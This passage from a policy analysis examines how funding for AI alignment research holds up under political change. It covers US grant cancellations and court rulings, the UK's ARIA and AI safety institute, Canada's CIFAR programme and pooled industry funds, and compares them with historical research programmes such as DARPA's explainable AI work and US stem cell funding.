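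The search would be fairly easy. Grant Witness publishes a table of disrupted awards with a history of each, and someone could search the titles and abstracts for terms such as "AI safety", "adversarial robustness", "interpretability" and "alignment". They would need to read every match, because some could be about unrelated subjects, such as robust bridges or laboratory safety. The 11 awards that NSF made in 2023 under its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme would be a good place to start, since most were probably still running in April 2025.

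A language model could do the first sort of grants by topic. Crockett, in *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025*, used a small OpenAI model to group cancelled grants by research area based on their abstracts. But for a topic with perhaps a few dozen grants, a handful of mistakes would change the answer.

The way officials chose which grants to cancel suggests that alignment was not a main target. The judges identified keywords about diversity and justice, and the White House list concerned misinformation. Research on AI for moderating social media was in more danger, because Trump's August order criticized NSF for funding "AI-powered social media censorship tools". Proposals to study bias in AI systems were also likely to contain the diversity and justice keywords.

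An alignment project could still have lost its grant for reasons unrelated to its research topic. NSF asks all applicants to explain how their work will benefit society, and many have answered by promising to recruit students from under-represented groups. The American Institute of Physics reported that NSF cancelled a grant for quantum education even though quantum research was supposedly a priority. Jessica Rosenberg, who led the project, suspected that the reason was the proposal's discussion of under-represented groups. The lab laid off three researchers it had hired to start in August. NSF had said it would not consider appeals.

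### Which court can restore a grant?

Under the Tucker Act, contract claims against the federal government go to the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but generally can't order an agency to reinstate a grant. District courts can order reinstatement, so researchers have tried to show that their cases aren't contract claims.

The Supreme Court made it much harder to challenge a grant cancellation in court on 21 August 2025, in a case about cancelled NIH grants. It ruled that the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people usually use to challenge agency decisions, doesn't let district courts hear claims based on research grants or enforce an obligation to pay them. But it left in place a lower court's decision against the internal NIH guidance behind the cancellations (Crowell & Moring, *Supreme Court Stays District Court Order Vacating NIH Grant Terminations*, 2025).

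According to the votes listed in SCOTUSblog's *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), four justices would have given the government everything it asked for and four would have given it nothing, so the split result depended on Justice Barrett. The ruling was also an emergency order, made while the case continued.

Researchers can still get some grants reinstated in court, as the University of California case *Thakur v. Trump* shows. Six researchers sued in June 2025, and District Judge Rita Lin ordered three agencies, including NSF, to reinstate two groups of grants. She covered researchers who had received form letters with no explanation specific to their grant, and those who had lost grants because of Trump's orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes.

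On 26 May 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the order for the DEI group only. It found that the agencies had probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by cancelling grants because of the viewpoint the grants seemed to express. The form-letter group lost because its complaint was too similar to the one in the NIH case. On 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal.

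| The university or researcher argues that | Court | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| The agency broke the grant agreement | Court of Federal Claims | Payment, but generally not reinstatement |
| The agency had no good reason to cancel the grant | Probably not a district court | No reinstatement |
| The agency's policy on what to fund is unlawful | District court | An end to the policy |
| The agency cancelled the grant to suppress a viewpoint | District court | Reinstatement |

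A researcher may have no court in which to sue. The government's agreement is usually with the university, so only the university has a contract to enforce. In a separate opinion in *Thakur*, Judge Morgan Christen accepted that this might keep researchers out of the Court of Federal Claims too, and pointed out that the law doesn't guarantee everyone access to a federal court. An alignment researcher whose grant was cancelled by form letter would then depend on the university's willingness to sue. Even then, the university might lose if the award's terms clearly allowed termination for a change of priorities.

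The free speech argument may not help that researcher much. The Ninth Circuit treated DEI as a point of view, because the term implies that excluding disadvantaged groups is wrong. Interpretability sounds more like a neutral topic. A researcher would have a better case if officials had searched for "AI safety" because they associated it with their political opponents. But the researcher would need evidence of that motive, whereas in *Thakur* the government didn't dispute why it had chosen the grants.

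The court also distinguished between ending a programme and cancelling selected grants within one. A government that wanted to stop funding alignment would therefore be legally safer closing a whole programme than cancelling awards to researchers it disliked. Researchers are now challenging a closure of that kind, having sued on 9 November over NSF's plan to phase out the office that funds 64% of American social science research (Muyskens (2026), in *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit*).

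*Thakur* has had large effects in California. Agencies cancelled more than $900 million in University of California grants between January and July 2025, and almost all of it has since been restored, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The last appeal covered only the NSF and humanities grants still in dispute. About $59 million remained on those grants, some of which run until November 2029, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*.

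Researchers elsewhere can cite the case but can't rely on it. Lin's order is preliminary and covers only the University of California, and the Supreme Court's decision not to hear the appeal wasn't an endorsement of the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. Claudia Polsky, a lawyer for the researchers, expects other courts to find the ruling persuasive but acknowledges that they don't have to follow it.

Even a grant that a court has restored may later be suspended. Grant Witness (2026) reported that 18 grants at the university's Berkeley campus were suspended in April 2026, including two that the court had earlier restored. Suspensions don't appear in public grant records, so there may be others.

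### Elected priorities against awarded terms

The government's case is that voters choose a president partly to decide how to spend public money. If old grants could not be cancelled, a new administration would spend much of its term paying for its predecessor's choices. In his order, Trump also complains about research that nobody can reproduce and grant money spent on university overheads. The Capital Research Center, an advocacy group, had made a similar argument for the 2020 rule in *CRC Applauds OMB’s New Guidance for Grants and Agreements*, saying it expected the power to terminate grants to improve efficiency and the stewardship of taxes.

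The government can also argue that universities accepted the terms, and that it may never recover money it pays under a court order, even if it later wins. The Supreme Court gave weight to the second argument in the NIH case because the researchers hadn't promised to repay anything.

Researchers reply that they hired staff and admitted students because they were counting on a multi-year award. Commenting on a similar proposal from the Education Department, Elizabeth Odders-White, a former finance professor, called it "nearly impossible" to run a research programme under constant threat of termination, according to Education Week's *The Future of Education Research* (2026). Until Trump's second term, the department could cancel active research for poor performance or missing reports, but not solely because its own priorities had changed.

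A dementia study at the University of California, Davis shows why researchers feel misled. NIH cancelled the $36 million grant in April 2025 because the study focused on diversity. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the first Trump administration had required that focus in the applications. NIH restored the grant after the press covered the case.

The government's argument is stronger for new grants, where it can change direction without breaking a commitment, than for projects already under way. Cancelling the $900,000 grant after 18 months saves at most $450,000, and the first $450,000 may have paid for only half an experiment. A new president can redirect the money for new awards at once, so waiting for existing grants to expire would delay the new priorities by a few years at most.

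## Which funding arrangements hold up best when politics changes?

A public agency with its own Act of Parliament is the best protected against ministers. Money that a government has committed to an outside charity probably comes next, and a unit inside a ministry is the least protected in law. But a research topic can lose its funding under any of these arrangements. Since late 2025 ARIA, the UK's agency for high-risk research, has dropped two planned funding calls from its AI safety programme and shifted the programme towards cybersecurity, apparently without any minister asking it to.

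### A unit inside a ministry

The UK institute is legally part of its department. Ministers can cut its budget during the year or change its remit in a speech, and the department can end a government-funded grant with about six weeks' notice.

Departments can also absorb semi-independent bodies quickly. According to DSIT, Building Digital UK, which works on national connectivity, stopped being a separate executive agency in November 2025 and became an ordinary part of the department. DSIT planned to absorb the UK Space Agency from 1 April 2026. By the end of July the government had decided to abolish DSIT itself, and none of these changes needed a new Act of Parliament.

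Being close to ministers can also bring money quickly. The UK institute got its extra £120 million within months of the summer's AI incidents, while a more distant body might have had to wait for the next spending review. A ministry unit therefore does well while ministers are interested in its work. CAISI in the US is in a similar position, and H.R. 9363 would make it harder to abolish.

### How far ARIA is protected from ministers

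Under the UK's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, no minister can dissolve ARIA by regulation until 2032. After that, both Houses of Parliament would have to approve the regulations. A government could abolish ARIA sooner by passing another Act, but it would have to do so in public and win the votes.

The 2022 Act still gives ministers three ways to influence ARIA:

- The responsible minister "may" give ARIA money and can attach conditions. There is no minimum, so a minister could leave ARIA in existence with almost nothing to spend.
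- The minister can give ARIA orders on national security grounds, and ARIA must obey.
- The minister appoints the chair and most of the other non-executive board members, and can remove them on any grounds the minister considers appropriate.

The second power may matter more for AI than for most of ARIA's research, because governments increasingly treat AI as a security problem. ARIA doesn't mention any such order in its published explanations of its changes to the AI safety programme.

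The promise that ministers won't choose ARIA's research is in weaker documents, which the government can revise without a vote. DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) leaves the choice of programmes to ARIA, "not ministers", but has no legal force. In the *ARIA independence agreement* from BEIS, the business department that first sponsored ARIA, the parties undertook not to direct ARIA's funding through legislation or other means. DSIT's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023) records that the government added a clause on climate targets two months after publication. The clause did little harm because it explicitly preserved ARIA's freedoms.

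Cutting the budget is probably the easiest of the three routes. Parliament approves ARIA's spending limit each year, but ARIA's research agreements last several years. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) puts its active research agreements at £514.1 million in March 2026. ARIA had spent about £145 million on research in the previous two years, so well over £300 million of those commitments probably depended on future budgets. If a minister halved the spending limit, which was £183.9 million in 2025–26, ARIA would have to choose which projects to cancel or shrink, and the minister could truthfully deny having chosen any of them.

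ARIA also spent £31.7 million less than its limit that year. It regards this as good management, since it would rather stop a weak project than use up its budget. A Treasury official looking for savings might see the underspend as a reason to cut ARIA's funding.

Ministers have supported ARIA so far. The Conservatives created it, and Labour increased its funding in the 2025 spending review. Since the end of DSIT, ARIA appears to answer to Jonathan Reynolds, the business and science secretary, while the UK institute belongs to the Cabinet Office. The UK's two main public funders of alignment research now have different ministers, so one decision is a little less likely to hurt both.

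The greatest political pressure on ARIA in 2026 came from Parliament and concerned its chair, Matt Clifford. At the start of September he joined the AI company Anthropic to run its international affairs, and planned to remain ARIA's chair. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, reported that a government department had already reviewed his plan to hold both roles and agreed safeguards. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest", and Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA five days after starting at Anthropic. According to Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, Reynolds asked him to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. His term would have run until August 2030. The new chair will help choose ARIA's senior executives, so any effect on its research will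 probably take time to appear.

### How Safeguarded AI changed direction

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is an attempt to use mathematical proof to make AI systems safe. Before an AI system took over a task such as balancing a power grid, it would have to supply a computer-checkable proof that it would stay within agreed limits. The original plan had three parts: building the mathematical tools, training specialised AI systems to use them, and testing the results in real industries.

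ARIA dropped the next stage of the second part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David "davidad" Dalrymple, explained that general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected and would soon be able to do much of what ARIA had planned to pay a specialist team for. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable, and he thought ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once and the chief executive agreed in a call, but Dalrymple mentions no minister being involved.

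ARIA later cancelled the second call for industrial applications as well, and moved that part of the programme towards cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to faster progress in AI, which had disproved an assumption that companies might not release dangerous models to the public. ARIA published a revised plan in May 2026 and has since put £22 million, more than a third of the programme's total, into eight cybersecurity projects. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices.

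Existing grants did much better than planned calls. ARIA let all the first-phase industrial projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few. When Dalrymple became an adviser in 2026 and Nora Ammann took over as director, ARIA promised the tool-building teams that their contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same. Researchers who were still preparing applications had no contract to protect them, and they lost out.

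The programme's total is still £59 million, so a budget table would show no change. It is less clear whether the programme still funds alignment research. Containing AI agents is a form of control research, but protecting a phone from hackers doesn't make an AI system act as its developers intend. The mathematical tools could serve either purpose. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 11 of the theory projects as active and at least seven as closed, though "closed" may just mean finished. The closed projects include Vanessa Kosoy's work on learning-theoretic AI safety, one of the projects closest to alignment theory.

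### Does protection from ministers protect a topic from its director?

ARIA's independence from ministers doesn't protect a research topic from ARIA's own directors, and may even leave it more exposed. ARIA's annual report describes a model that relies on directors being free to cut projects and move money "at short notice". A minister who wanted to end a line of research would have to get past ARIA's board and answer to Parliament, while the director of Safeguarded AI needed only a conversation and a call. Outsiders also have fewer ways to examine such a decision, because the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to ARIA.

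Directors also serve short terms, usually three years with a possible extension of up to two, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). It presents the handover from Dalrymple to Ammann as the system working as planned. ARIA wants its programmes to outlast the people who start them. But a new director brings new interests, and a topic that needs 20 years of work would need support from at least four directors in a row.

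There are good reasons to give directors this freedom. Dalrymple's reasons were specific and technical, and paying a team to build abilities that commercial models were about to acquire would have been wasteful. A minister cutting the same funding call to save money would have known much less about its value. A director can also protect a topic that ministers find dull. Formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, has done well at ARIA, perhaps partly because Kathleen Fisher, its chief executive since February 2026, is an expert in it.

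ARIA's grant terms are somewhat more favourable to recipients than the UK institute's. ARIA's *Individual Grant Funding Letter* (2024), a template for grants to individuals, lets either side end a grant with 60 days' notice. For the project costing £30,000 a month, that would allow about £59,000 of further spending, compared with £41,500 under the DSIT agreement. ARIA would also pay the recipient's unavoidable costs, which can include the cost of dismissing named staff hired for the project. It can cut a grant after a quarterly review, though both sides must sign the change and the recipient can't unreasonably refuse. Universities may have different terms.

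### Money handed to a charity

Canada gave about half of the money for its AI Safety Institute to CIFAR, a research charity outside government that also receives money from Alberta, Québec and private donors. The institute began with C$50 million over five years, according to Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. CIFAR received C$27 million of the government's money and uses it to run the institute's research programme for academics.

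Once the government has signed such an agreement, ministers can't move the money to another project as easily as they could within a department. They can still refuse to renew it, and may be able to end it early. The Canadian government usually pays such contributions in instalments, so CIFAR probably hasn't received the full C$27 million.

The programme had barely begun when Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau as prime minister in March 2025. In June, CIFAR awarded its first ten grants (Brooks, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, 2025). Each was worth C$100,000 for one year and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers. In July, Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced that the institute would give C$1 million to the Alignment Project through CIFAR (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Government of Canada partners with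 United Kingdom to invest in groundbreaking AI*, 2025).

This was a mild test, since both prime ministers were Liberals. A Conservative government might take a different view, and much of the money would still be unspent. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million in 2025. If the C$27 million is meant to last five years, that is less than half the average of C$5.4 million a year. A slow start leaves more for later calls, but unawarded money is also the easiest for a new government to take back.

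Alignment is only a small part of CIFAR's programme. Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the programme would begin with current and emerging risks and leave aside the possibility that AI might threaten humanity's survival. By February 2026 it had 16 projects, four of them from the Alignment Project. If the UK institute never runs another round of the Alignment Project, CIFAR's programme could continue for years with little alignment research.

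Those four awards are also short. Amii (2026), an Alberta research institute with two of the winners, confirms that each provides C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second. After the first year, C$340,000 of the C$1 million that the government announced will remain, which is enough to extend only two of the four projects, although CIFAR could presumably pay for the others from the rest of its programme. The decision on extensions is due in early 2027, and any project that is not extended will end without anyone having to cancel it.

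Since then Canadian ministers have promised more money, some of it for other subjects. Carney's AI strategy of June 2026 included C$50 million for the institute, according to BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. Narcity's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* described the strategy as light on timelines, so it is hard to tell whether the money doubles the original budget or replaces it when it runs out. On 3 December Solomon gave the institute another C$2 million for research on cyber defence, including the security of AI agents. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reported that this came days after an attack on federal systems. The C$2 million is almost as much as CIFAR awarded in all of 2025, so ministers can change an institute's balance of topics by adding money for the ones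 they prefer.

Canada's largest commitment bypasses open calls. Canada's November budget refers to C$150 million, alongside €100 million from Germany, for LawZero, the non-profit that also won an Alignment Project grant (Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026)). Canada's share is three times the institute's original budget. This is strong support for safe AI, but it depends on one organisation's success, and researchers elsewhere can't apply for it.

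### One fund, several purses

The Alignment Project's partners seem to manage at least some of their money separately. CIFAR pays the Canadian winners through its own programme. Renaissance Philanthropy, a charitable organisation, helps administer OpenAI's share, and Amazon offered cloud credits instead of cash.

This arrangement protects individual awards from other funders' decisions. A British minister can't cancel a grant that CIFAR pays for, and the Canadian teams should get their money even if the UK institute closes. But if CIFAR itself withdrew, no published commitment would oblige the remaining partners to take over its projects.

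To see when having many funders helps, suppose a fund has five, each with a one-in-five chance of leaving in a given year.

| | Chance of losing at least one funder | Chance of losing all five |
|---|---|---|
| Each funder decides independently | 67% | 0.03% |
| The other four do whatever the lead funder does | 20% | 20% |

If a fund has several funders that decide independently, small losses become common but a complete collapse is very unlikely. If they all follow the lead funder's decisions, the fund is no safer than one with a single funder.

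The Alignment Project is probably somewhere in between. Its money comes from British and Canadian taxpayers, companies and charities, which are unlikely to all run short at once. But these sources are not fully independent, because the contribution from ARIA, one of the partners, also depends on the British government.

More importantly, the partners rely on the UK institute to run the fund. When OpenAI explained its grant, it mentioned the institute's existing selection process and large pool of reviewed proposals. A company that gives for those reasons has much less reason to do so when there is no new round. The institute didn't open one in 2026, and none of the partners seems to have run a replacement. They may have funded alignment in other ways, and there is no clear public evidence that any of them left because of the pause. But the Alignment Project's next call still depended on its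 lead funder, however many others were willing to pay.

### The AI Safety Fund

A pool can also lose the organisation that runs it. This happened to the AI Safety Fund, an older fund that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in late 2023 with several charitable donors. It has had over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The same four companies founded the Forum, an industry association, but the independent Meridian Institute awarded the grants at first (Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*).

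In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing. The Forum has managed the fund directly ever since, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The fund has distributed two rounds of grants, the latest to projects chosen from more than 100 proposals, so it survived the loss of its administrator. But it lost its main safeguard, the separation between the companies and the people who distribute their money.

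The fund doesn't depend on any government's budget, but its calls have been no more regular than the UK institute's. The latest call the Frontier Model Forum lists closed in January 2025 and covered cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents, so alignment researchers would have had to fit their work under AI agents. OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences, a charitable funder, have supported both this fund and the Alignment Project. A researcher who applies to both may therefore be relying on some of the same donors.

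### What do the companies want from the research?

OpenAI has an interest in alignment research because it sells AI systems and customers want them to be reliable. It may also benefit from appearing responsible, and could prefer research on fixing its models to research that supports stricter regulation. OpenAI says it funds outside teams because they can explore ideas that don't fit a company's plans, including ideas that would matter if today's methods stopped working. That is a sensible reason, but OpenAI could have the other motives as well.

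OpenAI says its money didn't create a new selection process or influence the existing one. This is fairly believable for the first round, because the money went to proposals that reviewers had already vetted. In a future round, OpenAI could be a partner from the start. Under last round's rules, which let each funder score full proposals by its own criteria, that would give OpenAI more influence over which projects won.

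Company funding creates a further conflict of interest because the UK institute also tests leading companies' models. It had tested more than 30 advanced models by DSIT's last annual report. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money for the institute's largest grant programme, which could make officials reluctant to upset it. OpenAI's £5.6 million is small beside the institute's whole budget, so the pressure is probably weak at present. It would grow if ministers cut the public share of the fund and left companies to make up the difference. Company money would then keep the programme going but make it less independent.

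### What each arrangement protects

The ratings below are judgements based on the legal terms and on events up to early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the money, and how quickly | Institution | Programme | Award | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry unit: the UK institute | Ministers, within the year | Weak in law, but its budget has grown | Weak: the second round did not open | Moderate: 30 working days' notice | Weak: depends on the mandate and on staff |
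| Agency: ARIA | Ministers, through the yearly budget; directors, within days for a planned call | Strong until 2032 | Moderate: the budget lasted, the plan changed | Moderate: existing projects continued | Weak: depends on the director |
| Transfer: CIFAR | Ministers, by ending or not renewing the agreement; CIFAR, when one-year awards end | Strong: CIFAR has other income | Fairly strong while the agreement lasts | Strong for one year, uncertain for the second | Moderate: CIFAR chooses, but ministers can add money for other topics |
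| Pool: the Alignment Project | Each funder, for its own share; the lead funder, by not opening a call | Weak: the fund relies on the UK institute | Weak without the lead funder | Fairly strong if another funder leaves | Moderate: several funders already support it |

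## What happens to a research topic when its government money stops?

Research on a topic often continues after its government money stops, but junior researchers leave quickly, and the work continues mainly where another funder will pay for it. Most Alignment Project grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to tell whether alignment research will follow this pattern. The best evidence comes from American medical research, where economists can follow thousands of scientists through grant and tax records, and from a few well-known programmes that ended long enough ago to judge what happened afterwards.

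### How much money does it take to move a scientist?

NIH, the US medical research funder, sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used 453 of these calls for applications, from 2006 to 2009, to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change what they study. For each call, Myers measured how closely the subject matched a scientist's earlier papers, then looked at who applied.

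Most scientists applied for funding only when the call was already close to their work, and the amount of money mattered much less. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call affected whether they applied about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile of closeness.

In an example from Myers's appendix, a researcher who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys might next test a dengue vaccine in monkeys, or work on a DNA vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV. These subjects look closely related to an outsider, but the researcher would need to expect about four times as much grant money to choose the DNA vaccine. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers estimated that a 30% change of direction costs roughly $4 million, more than any of NIH's common grants provide.

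Winning one of these grants changed what scientists worked on. To separate the money's effect from the applicants' quality, Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

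The $4 million figure is probably too high for alignment. A biologist who changes subject may have to buy equipment costing over $100,000, whereas a computer scientist can often use the same machines. NIH staff also told Myers that they use these calls to fill gaps, meaning subjects that scientists had been avoiding. Alignment is more fashionable, as the competition for Alignment Project grants showed. But the average grant from that fund was only about $600,000, so the money probably went mostly to people who were already close to the topic or made a fairly small change of subject.

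Scientists who change subject may also have less influence afterwards. In *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, Ryan Hill and colleagues (2025) studied millions of papers and patents and found that the further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact their new work had. This was also true when an outside event, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, had drawn them into a new subject. An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the study had paid too little attention to the benefits of changing subject, and suggested that the rewards might come later. That delay seems especially plausible for a new topic, where few researchers are yet publishing work that could cite earlier papers.

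The difficulty of switching fields can help or hurt a topic. A professor who tries alignment for one grant can easily return to an old specialism, while a student who has only worked on alignment would find it harder to leave. Neither study tested this directly, but together they suggest that public money does more to help a topic survive when it trains newcomers than when it temporarily funds established researchers. If so, the UK institute's decision not to fund full PhDs may make alignment research less likely to outlast its funding.

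### How quickly do people leave?

A funding gap of about a month is enough to make some laboratory staff leave. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied NIH's main research grant, which usually lasts four or five years and which scientists can then apply to renew. NIH eventually renewed every grant in the study, but for about a fifth of them the new money arrived more than 30 days after the old money ran out. The researchers used tax and earnings records from 2005 to 2018 to compare staff in those laboratories with staff in laboratories that had no gap.

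The sample included about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories that had only one of these grants. After a funding gap, they were 3 percentage points more likely to disappear from US employment records, a relative increase of almost 40%. The increase was 6.1 points for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, but there was no such effect on faculty, who usually have long-term contracts.

About half of the people who disappeared from the records seem to have left the country. Most of them also published less than before. Those who kept working in the US earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued, so they don't seem to have moved to better-paid jobs in industry.

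Two further results matter for alignment:

- Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than gaps of one to three months. Most of the harm therefore comes early, and an alignment team facing a five-month gap may lose its postdoc just as surely as one facing 17 months.
- Gaps had no measurable effect on staff in laboratories with more than one of these grants, a group of about 13,500 people. A second grant could pay their salaries while the first was late.

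Universities could cover a short funding gap, but the scientists Tham and colleagues interviewed said that such help was usually too small to save jobs. One described a technician who had found another job before the money came. In an earlier study, Tham (2023) found that laboratories whose funding was interrupted cut their spending by half over more than a year, and by over 90% in the worst month, mostly by paying fewer people.

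The study covers only grants that NIH eventually renewed, so it can't measure the effect of losing money for good, which is presumably larger. But the laboratories didn't know at the time whether NIH would renew their grants, and their staff had to decide whether to wait. People on an expiring alignment grant face the same decision, with less reason to expect a renewal.

Gaps like these may be getting more common. After the federal grant terminations of 2025, NIH was also slow to award grants in early 2026. *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies* (Powers Health, 2026) reported that one NIH institute might leave up to $500 million unspent because it had too few staff to process grants.

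### How often do governments end programmes?

Government programmes end or change more often than their reputation for permanence suggests. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that US federal programmes are most vulnerable in their first decade, when each has a 4% to 5% chance every year of ending or being changed into something else. If that risk is the same every year, between 34% and 40% of programmes will have ended or changed fundamentally within ten years.

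Patashnik was describing *After Enactment* (2010), in which Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed the federal domestic programmes that Congress created between 1971 and 2003. Programmes were more likely to be in trouble when the party balance in Congress had shifted since they began. If the current Republican Congress writes US CAISI into law in December, a Democratic Congress will take charge of it a month later, which is the kind of shift associated with trouble in the study. This is less worrying than it would be for a partisan programme, because both parties support the bill.

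The study is a poor guide to smaller schemes. Congress never created NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme by name, and an agency can drop a programme like that without any change in the law. Such schemes probably face an annual risk of being dropped well above 5%.

### Four programmes and what followed them

| Programme | Money | What ended | What continued | Who paid afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
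| DARPA's explainable AI programme, 2017–2021 | $6.5m for one university team alone | The programme, on schedule | Research on explaining AI decisions | The EU, national funders and companies |
| Ethics research in the Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | 3% to 5% of a project costing about $3bn | The genome project | The ethics grants | Mainly NIH, as before |
| US research on human embryonic stem cells under the 2001 restriction | $24m of federal money in 2005 | Hopes of federal money for work on new cells | The research, after a dip | Donors, companies, foreign partners and later some states |
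| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–1992, with a short follow-on | Over ¥50bn | The project and its special computers | A smaller field of logic programming | Universities, while the ministry moved to other subjects |

#### Explainable AI

DARPA announced its explainable AI programme in 2016 and started the research in 2017. It wanted AI systems whose decisions people could understand, without reducing their accuracy.

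DARPA's programme enlarged an existing topic, which is easier than starting one. According to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist John McCarthy had described the idea by 1958, and researchers had used the abbreviation XAI since 2004. The name became popular after DARPA adopted it.

Funders besides DARPA were also backing explainable AI before its programme ended in 2021, so researchers leaving the programme had other places to seek support. *Applications of Explainable AI for 6G* (2021) lists several projects under the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme, including one on satellite data that ran from 2021 to 2023. CHIST-ERA, a European funding network, had backed another 12 projects in 2019. *Algorithmic Governance for Explainability* (2023) describes four principles for explainable systems that NIST proposed in the US in 2021,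 including that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output.

It is hard to say how much of this DARPA caused. Neural networks were spreading into medicine and banking at the time, and people would have wanted explanations of the networks' decisions anyway. The topic survived, but many researchers now work on a different question, and part of DARPA's original aim may have been lost. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), written by participants in the programme, stresses that it was meant to help a system's users as well as its developers, and that designing explanations for people who aren't AI experts was difficult. Much of today's interpretability research is for developers.

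#### Stem cells

In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining them meant destroying embryos, so federal funding was controversial from the start. Thomson had relied on money from the biotechnology company Geron. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal grants for research on cell lines that already existed, but not for creating or studying new ones.

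The decision didn't cancel any grants, because NIH had invited proposals under Bill Clinton but had not yet paid for any of this work. Bush was the first president to fund it. Scientists were disappointed because they had expected fewer conditions and most of the permitted cell lines were contaminated with mouse cells and had little value for treating patients.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates how the restriction affected American stem cell research. It counts the later papers, in the US and elsewhere, that cited the leading stem cell papers from before the restriction. It then does the same for RNA interference, another breakthrough of the late 1990s, which the restriction didn't affect. The RNA interference counts show roughly how American stem cell research would have grown without the restriction.

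American output fell 35% to 40% below the expected level, but most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. The field recovered between 2004 and 2007, though only researchers at elite universities caught up almost completely. Americans who worked with foreign partners also suffered less than those who didn't.

The estimate relies on citation counts, which capture only research that builds on the original papers. They would miss a scientist who gave up and moved to an unrelated subject, or one who found an entirely new way to make the cells. The estimate also depends on the comparison subject. If American laboratories took up RNA interference unusually fast, the stem cell shortfall would look larger than it was.

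State grants can't have started the field's recovery, which began in 2004. Several states promised money, but New Jersey was the first to pay for research projects, in December 2005, and even by 2007 only a small part of the states' money had reached researchers. Private donors, companies and foreign partners are more likely explanations. Furman and colleagues think private funding roughly matched federal funding in those years, although nobody kept good records of the private money.

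A scientist who used private money for new cell lines and also had a federal grant for old ones had to run two physically separate laboratories. Harvard could raise money for this from donors interested in diabetes, but a smaller university might have struggled to do so.

The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argued that the restriction had increased funding by provoking states, companies and donors into action. Total funding may have risen, but that would have helped little at a university without rich donors. The new money also did not remove the need for federal support. Barack Obama lifted the restriction in 2009, but Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick (2012) were still asking for more federal money on steadier terms in *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research*.

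#### Ethics and the human genome

The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA, set aside part of its budget for research on the ethical, legal and social effects of genetics. James Watson, who first led NIH's part of the project, began with 3%. Congress later required NIH's genome institute to spend at least 5% of its budget on this research. The project finished in 2003, but the institute still pays for the research.

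Genetic privacy research is the weakest test of the four, because its funding never stopped. It is more useful as an example of how to protect funding. Scholars did not have to persuade politicians every year that the subject deserved a grant, because their budget was a share of the sequencing budget and rose with it. A budget set this way also falls when the larger one does, and it makes the topic dependent on one funder.

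A similar rule at the UK institute, reserving 5% of its planned budget of £60 million a year, would guarantee £3 million a year for outside alignment grants, about a ninth of what the Alignment Project's first round cost. That would prevent a year with no grants, but it wouldn't support a field of the present size.

#### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer that would use many processors together to solve problems by logical inference. A central institute in Tokyo, ICOT, ran the research with staff on loan from companies such as Fujitsu and NEC.

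ICOT built working machines, but they never found a market because ordinary computers had improved faster than ICOT had planned for. In the 1990s the ministry funded a new programme that included neural networks. Logic programming survived at universities and in some specialised industrial uses, but on a far smaller scale than its supporters had hoped in 1982.

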